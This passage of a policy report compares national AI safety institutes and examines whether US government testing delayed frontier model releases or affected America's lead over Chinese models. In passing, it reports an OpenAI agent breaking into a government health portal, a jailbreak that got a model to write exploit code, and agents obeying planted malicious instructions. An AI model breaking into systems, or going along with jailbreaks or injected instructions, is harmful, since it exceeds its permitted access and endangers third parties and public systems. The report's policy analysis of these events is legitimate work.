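|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Industry department | A$29.8 million over four years | — | Testing models, advising regulators |
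| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | — | Research and evaluation |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Named in May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | — | Research and testing methods |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10–20 billion won a year (planned) | At least 30 (planned) | Research and evaluation |
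| Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) | February 2024 | Secretariat in a government technology agency | ¥8.8 billion in extra funds for fiscal 2025 | 31 | Guides, evaluation tools, standards |
| France's INESIA | January 2025 | Prime minister's national security secretariat | — | — | Evaluation and research |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry, with universities | Perhaps ₹200 million at first | — | Research and tools based on Indian data |
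| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | About 60 | Enforcing the AI Act |

Only the EU AI Office can compel a company to cooperate. Kenya also belongs to the International Network but had not announced any details of an institute when it joined.

The estimate of the EU office's staff comes from the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), which also puts the US centre at about 60 people and the UK institute at about 200. That ratio fits Transformer's "more than three times". The Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), puts the US centre at only about 30 people, but that figure dates from 2024.

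Japan's ¥8.8 billion is roughly five times what Congress gives the US centre in a year. The sums are not quite comparable, because the Japanese money is a one-off and also pays for other things, including robot safety research at another institute. Still, the equivalent sum a year earlier was only ¥380 million.

### Australia's office inside a ministry

Opening an office in an existing ministry is the easiest way to start, since it usually needs no new law. Australia did this, announcing its institute on 25 November 2025 and planning to have it working by April 2026. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefings that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom-of-information law, describes a branch of the department with four teams. One looks for new risks, one tests models, one advises government agencies,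 and one tracks whether regulators act on what they learn.

Being inside government also helps the office work with other agencies. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, among its technical partners. The institute also has memorandums of understanding with frontier AI developers.

But the institute has to follow civil service rules. Officials expected recruiting staff and buying computer systems to take several months and to slow over the summer holidays. The department also decided that the institute would reach companies and the public mainly through a separate body, the National AI Centre, which makes the institute less visible than its UK counterpart.

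The Australian institute was also short of money, with A$3.5 million for its first financial year. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that at a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock compared its budget with the much larger British one and with Canada's. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the institute would grow, and that it would advise rather than regulate.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics portal. *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. The institute is advisory and, according to the briefings, "has no statutory powers", so it could not have required OpenAI to report the break-in sooner.

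On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate to make frontier developers operating in Australia report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluations. A new regulator could penalise those that refused. The institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This would separate testing from enforcement and give the testers a right of access, which neither the British nor the American testers have. The law firm Piper Alderman's commentary, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), notes that the government has not yet published a draft bill or start date, or said which models the law would cover.

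Australia could also end up with the duplication that critics of the first wave feared. Besides the institute, the National AI Centre and the new regulator, it plans an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to coordinate the design of its AI standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

Canada's institute is also an office in a ministry, but it works with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. That could give it access to academics who would not take a civil service job.

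### Singapore's university centre

In May 2024 Singapore named an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI safety institute. The centre had been founded at Nanyang Technological University in 2022, so the institute had researchers, premises and a budget from the first day, and could join the International Network that November.

A university is a good place to develop testing methods because researchers can publish, work with foreign colleagues and spend years on problems that ministers have not asked about. Singapore runs an international red-teaming challenge, in which people attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. J-AISI brought Japanese private security companies to the January 2026 round.

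A university centre has difficulty turning research into government decisions because it does not normally see intelligence about hostile states or sit in on ministers' discussions. Singapore's centre works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency for the digital economy, which is better placed to turn findings into policy. A new name may also change little, and in 2024 Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre had really become like the British and American institutes.

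South Korea put its institute inside a large government research institute for electronics and telecommunications. This should bring it closer to the state than a university would, while keeping it among engineers. Japan's Cabinet Office groups South Korea, Singapore and Canada as countries that rely on open-source tools and their research communities. I would group Canada with Australia, because Canada's institute belongs to a ministry.

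### Japan's dozen ministries

J-AISI is meant to bring the whole government together. Its secretariat is in the Innovation Platform Agency (IPA), but a council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy for it. Slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) list 12 ministries and agencies, from defence to agriculture, and five research and technology organisations.

This arrangement lets J-AISI draw on a wide range of outside expertise. Health officials know things about hospitals that AI testers do not, and J-AISI has working groups on healthcare and robotics with dozens of outside organisations. It can also use research done elsewhere. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and J-AISI shared it with other countries under J-AISI's name.

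J-AISI acknowledges the drawbacks in its annual report. The report calls it a "virtual organization" whose members work under different rules for handling information, and says its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. Limits on civil service pay also make hiring harder. By contrast, the report says, Britain put policy and technical decisions in one ministry.

The Cabinet Office was harsher in April, judging that J-AISI lacked the people and money to build its own evaluation tools or test models, and had produced only safety guides for companies. It also said J-AISI had not checked models for backdoors. J-AISI says in its annual report that it developed an evaluation tool and released it as open-source software in September 2025. But the Cabinet Office says J-AISI paid NEC and other companies to build a tool, then published it under its own name. If this is the same tool,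 as seems likely, both accounts are true, but the Cabinet Office's is better evidence of what J-AISI's own staff could do.

In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff at Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), "like the UK". The Cabinet Office's road map is slower, with 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. Ministries were asked to lend 13 officials by about July 2026. A committee of the ruling party also wanted J-AISI to be able to pay experts more than civil servants. It proposed making the Cabinet Office one of the body's formal supervisors, which would need a change in the law. That could bring stronger backing from the centre of government, but it would add another supervisor to an organisation that already complains of too many layers.

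Japan's government increased J-AISI's role again after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) reported that a draft national AI plan in June gave J-AISI more responsibility for evaluating advanced models. The cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July, according to the South Korean newspaper Asia Today.

J-AISI will still depend on others for access to the models. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, but the main points in the Cabinet Office's summary are sharing information, developing tools and exchanging views, with no promise of early access. Under the June draft, J-AISI was to seek access through developers and foreign governments, Asia Today reported. Neither route is secure, as Ross Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that no organisation outside the US had access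 to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

J-AISI, too, raises the familiar worry about closeness to industry, because its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings. Sompo does not make frontier models, so this is a milder conflict than hiring from OpenAI, but insurers use AI and have an interest in the guidance J-AISI writes for companies.

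France and India use looser versions of the same design. France's INESIA links existing agencies and laboratories. India's institute has a hub in the electronics ministry and "spokes" in universities and companies, which carry out the projects. Both can draw on many experts without hiring them, but they have to persuade other organisations to put the institute's work first.

### The EU AI Office

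The EU AI Office is part of DG Connect, the European Commission's technology department. It enforces the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models, has a unit for AI safety, and represents the EU alongside the institutes in the International Network. It also promotes the use of AI, so like the US Commerce Department, it has to encourage an industry while dealing with its risks.

If the office suspects that an American model on sale in Europe could help people carry out serious cyberattacks, it can demand the developer's documents. It can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, and require the company to act if it finds a serious risk. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, so a company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Act, as passed in 2024, allowed these fines from August 2026.

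A developer that sells in Europe therefore cannot stop answering the office, though it can still launch elsewhere first or keep a model out of Europe. A company has less reason to volunteer an embarrassing discovery to an office that can fine it, so bodies that rely on voluntary testing may hear about some problems sooner.

A law is also slow to change and subject to political pressure. In November 2025 the Commission announced a 16-month delay to a different part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI. The objections of Ted Cruz and other American critics apply much more to the AI Office than to any of the institutes without legal powers.

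### China's counterpart

In 2024 China's nearest equivalent was the Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of organisations working on AI safety. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it. It had an English-language website but no Chinese one, and its members might well have done the projects listed there even if the network had not existed. This suggests the network was aimed largely at foreigners.

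In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit and presented it as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing universities and research bodies, some of them state-run, rather than a government testing office.

The Cabinet Office's survey of AI policies describes China's approach as state management, in contrast to Japan's reliance on voluntary action. China's most visible bid for influence has been diplomatic. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and it has offered help to developing countries.

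If the US centre closed, China would have no obvious rival centre ready to take over the work. China could still gain influence through diplomacy, but it was already seeking influence that way while the US centre was testing models.

### What governments want from them

Most official descriptions of these bodies put safety first, but they usually add other aims. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton wrote that the institute would help keep Australians safe, then turned to investment, productivity and living standards. The institute's third goal is to shape international governance "in Australia's interests". For a country that builds few frontier models, a testing body is partly a way to have something to contribute when others discuss the rules.

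Japan is the most open about its economic aims. The Cabinet Office's draft says J-AISI exists to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The draft also calls for international standards that make Japanese industry more competitive. The stated aim of the Cabinet Office's J-AISI project on guides, tools and benchmarks is to increase private investment in AI. India's institute is supposed to promote domestic research that uses Indian data and reflects the country's languages and cultures.

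Japan also comes closest to treating its institute as a route to leadership. The Cabinet Office says J-AISI must grow so that Japan can lead in making international rules, and the ruling party's committee wants developers around the world to send the institute their models before release. Japan is seeking leadership in standards and testing, and wants to match Britain. The Cabinet Office notes that the US centre changed its name and purpose, but does not present this as an opening for Japan.

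Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called his country "a first mover" in November when discussing mandatory safeguards. The EU wants to be a world leader in AI, and its 2025 plan relies on computing infrastructure, data, skills, wider adoption and simpler compliance with its rules. None of these governments has presented its testing body as a way to overtake the US in building AI.

The foreign bodies also don't seem to be expanding because the US centre is weaker. Japan's new plan responded to Claude Mythos, and Australia's followed the break-in by an OpenAI agent. Both governments were reacting to what American companies had built, and might well have done the same if the US centre had been flourishing, although a stronger centre might have given them more warning.

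None of the eight is known to have closed its institute or cut its budget. Japan has greatly increased its spending, and Australia has funded its institute for four years and promised A$7.9 million a year after that. The evidence is weaker for Singapore and South Korea. Their available budget figures date from 2024, so a later cut could have attracted little notice abroad.

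## Does government testing slow American companies?

Critics of the US centre fear that government testing causes harmful delays for American companies. For almost two years after the first testing agreements, there was little public sign of this. In summer 2026, however, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, one for 19 days, and persuaded OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models by 13 days. The centre's critics and supporters disagree about whether testing caused these delays.

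### What companies give the centre

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The agreements did not provide for public reporting and left out other frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

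According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, by the time it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

Developers often provide the centre with versions of a model that have reduced safeguards or none. If a model refuses to help with an attack, evaluators learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, although Lutnick had assigned the centre only unclassified tests.

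NIST does not say how long an evaluation takes. Forty evaluations in the 20 months after the first agreements is about two a month, but several could have run at once. Recent launches suggest that government access before release lasts for weeks, at least for the most capable models. The US government, the UK institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the weeks before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month.

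Giving government evaluators weeks of access to a model does not necessarily delay its launch, because they can work while the developer does its own safety testing. Suppose a company plans to test a model throughout March and release it on 1 April. A government evaluation that runs from 1 to 31 March would take up some staff time but would not delay the launch. If the company could have launched on 10 March, waiting for the same evaluation would delay it by three weeks.

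### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump refused to sign on 21 May, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary process. The director of the NSA would use classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities made it a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. These partners could include companies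 that run critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that. A public launch could come well over a month after government access begins. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, suggested that developers consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules.

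Sacks had pointed out that the order disclaims licensing, but Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and was an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

The centre does not appear in the order. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work on testing and consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. NIST is not on the order's list of bodies for the NSA's director to consult about which models to cover.

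### Fable and Mythos go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of cyber-defence partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

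On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, reportedly giving it as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. The company tested weaker models and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that the model was not uniquely dangerous. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Since the government has not published its evidence, outsiders cannot tell which account is fairer.

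Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block Amazon's technique. It worked in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests, which made the product somewhat less useful to customers. Mythos became available again to some US organisations on 26 June, and Fable to the public on 1 July.

The order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick's letter withdrawing the order cited the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", broadly the danger of the models reaching the wrong people. Anthropic says the centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though the centre has not published its results. But nothing suggests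 that the centre asked for the shutdown.

### OpenAI waits to release GPT-5.6

Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A person familiar with the talks said the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

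On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that the company had planned an open launch that day, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI released the model fully on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This 13-day gap is the clearest measurement so far of a delay caused by the government, because OpenAI's intended date is public.

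A single anonymous source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the centre did the additional testing before the full release and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Transformer called the centre peripheral to the decisions about GPT-5.6. Both accounts can be true if the centre ran the tests and the White House decided when OpenAI should go ahead with the full release.

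The White House denied making any such decision. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models. That is the legal position under the June order, but it is hard to believe OpenAI felt free to refuse two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline.

OpenAI did not reject testing itself, but it said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. Altman later said government testing was good as long as companies could understand the process, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). He did not say what OpenAI changed during the talks, so outsiders cannot judge whether the changes were worth the wait.

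### A framework the public cannot read

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary AI testing framework that Trump ordered in June. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

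In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models the framework covered and who had access to it. It was also unclear whether participating companies could still share models with foreign governments, which matters a great deal to the UK institute.

The centre's role in the framework is equally unclear. In July, Transformer cited reports that the centre would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, but the June order had put other agencies in charge.

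The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA would both set the standard and decide which models met it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposed using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they do not depend on developers for money. It conceded that this would take extra time and resources.

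The framework has not stopped releases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 both came out within about a month of the framework's completion. But outsiders can't tell whether either model was late without the companies' original schedules.

### Did testing turn into control?

Critics can present the summer as a single process in which voluntary testing became control over releases. Londoño saw a disguised licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made the same criticism by 26 June, adding that even the administration did not seem to know what companies had to do to satisfy it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress feared that the president could use the system to favour some companies over others. The geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such limits could slow American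 innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad.

GPT-5.6 is the critics' best example. OpenAI was ready to launch the model, but the White House asked the company to wait, and the centre ran tests during the delay. If no one in the government had wanted to test it, OpenAI would probably have released it to everyone on 26 June.

The Anthropic case fits their argument less well, because Fable had already been through government testing and had been on sale for three days when officials acted on a finding by Amazon. But according to the Atlantic Council's account of Lutnick's letter, Anthropic got the export controls lifted by agreeing to coordinate with the government on future models. An emergency measure thus led to a lasting obligation, which is close to what Sacks had feared from voluntary rules.

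Supporters blame the delays on officials who acted without a strong technical body to guide them. The main question about Fable was a technical one, whether Amazon's method gave an attacker anything that weaker models did not already offer. A capable testing office could probably have answered this in days by running the same tasks on several models, as Anthropic did.

There was also no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. A voluntary standard like this is well within NIST's normal work. If one had existed in June, officials and Anthropic would at least have based their arguments on the same criteria.

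The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model before the shutdown, which weakens the supporters' argument. Anthropic does not say whether the centre had judged the original safeguards strong by 12 June. If it had, officials either did not hear its view or overruled it. The GPT-5.6 delay fits the supporters' argument better. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month before the limited release, so a larger centre with access from the start might have finished its tests in time for the planned launch.

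There is little evidence that the centre's routine testing slowed American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI lost weeks of sales because of other officials' decisions, though testing caused some unknown part of OpenAI's wait. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the improvised process had left some people in the industry wishing for Biden-style regulation.

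Apart from the lost sales, the most obvious damage was to customers' confidence. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer if the US could suddenly "turn off the switch", according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The effect on research is harder to see, but Anthropic promised the government dedicated teams and significant computing power for testing and joint research. It might otherwise have used some of those people and computers to develop new models.

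### Private auditors

Leading AI companies and the White House have since agreed on a form of oversight that relies less on government testers. Their Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities appears to be the agreement that Trump announced shortly before creating the Super Intelligence Force. According to the Cato Institute, each company promises to do four things:

1. Set up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
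2. Give an internal team the power to make sure that those controls work.
3. Hire an external auditor to check the controls and the team.
4. Have an independent committee of its board oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

Auditing a company's procedures should cause fewer delays than testing each model before release, because an auditor can do it at any time of year. The Cato Institute liked the flexibility and that companies could choose auditors who had no government licence. It also thought the promises might be enforceable, since the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke a public commitment.

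But it found the government's side of the bargain much too vague. The commitment does not specify who decides whether controls are robust, what penalties a company might face, or whether a good audit protects it from export controls. A new developer that had not signed would have no clear obligations. Smaller companies had no say in rules that courts might later treat as the industry standard.

A company can also follow its procedures perfectly and still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has looked for. Auditors might find it if they also tested the model, but they would then need much the same access and time as the centre. A company that picks its own auditor may also prefer a lenient one. The commitment could therefore work alongside government testing, but it is a poor replacement. It also would not have prevented the Fable shutdown, because it does not limit what officials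 can do.

### What would settle the question

The government could answer much of this question by publishing four dates for each evaluation: when the developer gave access, when the evaluators reported, when the company had planned to launch, and when it did. These dates would not reveal how to misuse a model. Companies would have to record the planned launch date before testing began, because afterwards they would have an incentive to blame the government for their own delays.

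Comparing how long tested and untested models take to reach the public would also help, but simple averages would mislead. Evaluators concentrate on the most capable models, which probably need more safety work from their developers anyway. A fairer comparison would match models of similar ability, preferably from the same company.

The June order may have accidentally created a better test. Models just above and just below the NSA's threshold have nearly the same hacking abilities, but only those above it can go through the 30-day process. If those models consistently took longer to reach the public, the process would be the likely cause. This comparison would take years because there are so few frontier models, and only people with security clearances could do it because the threshold is classified. Congress could ask its own auditors to start collecting the dates now.

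## Has America's technical and commercial lead depended on the centre?

American companies built the best AI models before the US centre opened. They still built the best ones in November 2026, months after the White House had removed one of the centre's directors and told the centre to stop publishing model assessments. The American lead therefore doesn't seem to depend on a strong centre, at least over a year or two. It is harder to tell whether the centre has slightly helped or hurt the lead, or affected sales.

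### How far ahead American models are

In late November the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, which the research firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Fable 5.2 also set a record of 174 on an index from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, beating the 169 scored by another American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

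An 18-point gap is hard to interpret, so researchers often estimate how much earlier an American model reached the same level. Epoch AI found that from 2023 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Those data seem to end in December 2025, and estimates for 2026 vary from about two weeks to nine months.

The lowest estimates of America's lead followed the release of Kimi K3 in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 trailed only two very recent American models on Artificial Analysis's index. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index had already called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model led by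 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

These claims are overstated. A few percentage points can represent many months of progress, especially on tests where most leading models score close to 100%. Chinese models also do better on public tests than on private ones. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to the Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese developers may be tailoring their models to the public tests, possibly without realising it.

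Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, but it did not separate the models by country. Journalists often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and the US, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. An American lead of somewhat more than half a year seems a reasonable estimate for late 2026.

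### The centre's tests of Chinese models

The centre has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. It describes its method most clearly in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May (CAISI, 2026). It tested V4 Pro and several American models on nine benchmarks in five subjects, from hacking to mathematics, then combined the results using a technique that examiners use to compare students.

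The technique gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, with each subject counting equally. The evaluators can then look for an earlier American model with about the same ability.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 on the centre's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's closest American match was GPT-5, then about eight months old. The tests DeepSeek chose for its own report had suggested a gap of only two months.

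| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

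The first three benchmarks account for most of the gap, and a single ability score doesn't show this unevenness. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and almost matched it in science, so a customer who mainly wants answers to exam-style questions would notice little difference.

The centre built two of those three benchmarks and keeps one of them, PortBench, private, so outsiders cannot check it. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised the possibility of a political agenda and noted that Artificial Analysis's scores showed a steady gap, not a growing one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given critics grounds for suspicion in September 2025, when he said the centre's first DeepSeek evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates".

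There are still good reasons to trust the eight-month figure. The centre chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and Tveit Ihle's estimate from private tests was very similar. The centre also published findings that did not suit Lutnick. In September it had reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but by May it had found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than the American model.

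That September evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by a third party.

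Later Chinese models show that poor security is not a permanent feature of Chinese AI. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But it attempted all ten tasks that involved building a working cyberattack.

Two choices in the GLM-5.2 tests make the results a less reliable guide for customers. The evaluators ran the Chinese models on the centre's servers, so security might differ on the developers' paid services. They also turned off some of the American models' safeguards when measuring ability, so the public versions would probably help less with hacking than the tested ones.

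The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 are the best evidence against the claim that China had caught up in July. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test based on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the best models managed about 20 times. The results are preliminary and cover only hacking, but the gap looks longer than a few weeks.

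### Countries that spend more on testing

Britain isn't ahead of the US in AI models, even though its testing institute receives about eight times as much money as the American centre. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the US. This suggests that funding a testing body well doesn't lead to better models. Epoch credits the models of Google DeepMind, an American-owned company based in London, to both countries. DeepMind's success doesn't show that testing helps, since the company is more than a decade older than the UK institute.

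In 2025 Japan also gave its institute several times the US centre's annual appropriation, but no Japanese model has reached the frontier of Epoch's index. China has no comparable government testing office, yet its companies built 30 major models in 2025, compared with 50 by American companies, according to the Stanford figures in Business Today.

This comparison shows that the country with the biggest testing budget doesn't necessarily have the best models. It can't show that testing makes no difference, because so few countries build frontier models and they differ in many other ways. Britain may also spend more on testing because it has fewer leading developers and wants some influence over what foreign companies build.

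### Before and after the centre lost ground

Measuring the American lead before and after the administration weakened the centre avoids some of the problems of comparing countries. The estimates below use different tests, so small changes between them mean little. The November estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measures cyber ability, though Tom's Hardware wrongly described it as a measure of general ability.

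| When | Estimated gap | What it measures | The centre at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 7 months on average | Chinese and American models in many subjects | Opened; faced possible layoffs and was renamed in 2025 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects | Director removed in April | CAISI |
| July 2026 | About 6 months | GLM-5.2 in several subjects | Told in June to stop publishing assessments | CAISI |
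| July 2026 | 4–5 months | Two Chinese open-weight models on short hacking tasks | Same as above | AISI |
| November 2026 | 6–7 months | GLM-5.3 in hacking | No permanent director | Barry |

The smaller gaps in July came soon after the White House intervened, but this timing is weak evidence that the American lead depended on the centre. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, only about two months after Collin Burns lost his job as director, and must have started work on it much earlier. By November the gap in hacking was no smaller, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the general gap could reach nine months, even though the centre had not recovered.

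These figures also don't show that weakening the centre helped American companies. Models take many months to develop, so a change made in spring 2026 might not affect them until 2027 or later. The centre also kept testing models privately throughout, so nobody has yet seen what would happen without it.

The size of the lead is also no guide to influence over standards or to what American officials know about unreleased models.

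### Chips, money and people

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is about 41,000 times the centre's $10 million annual appropriation.

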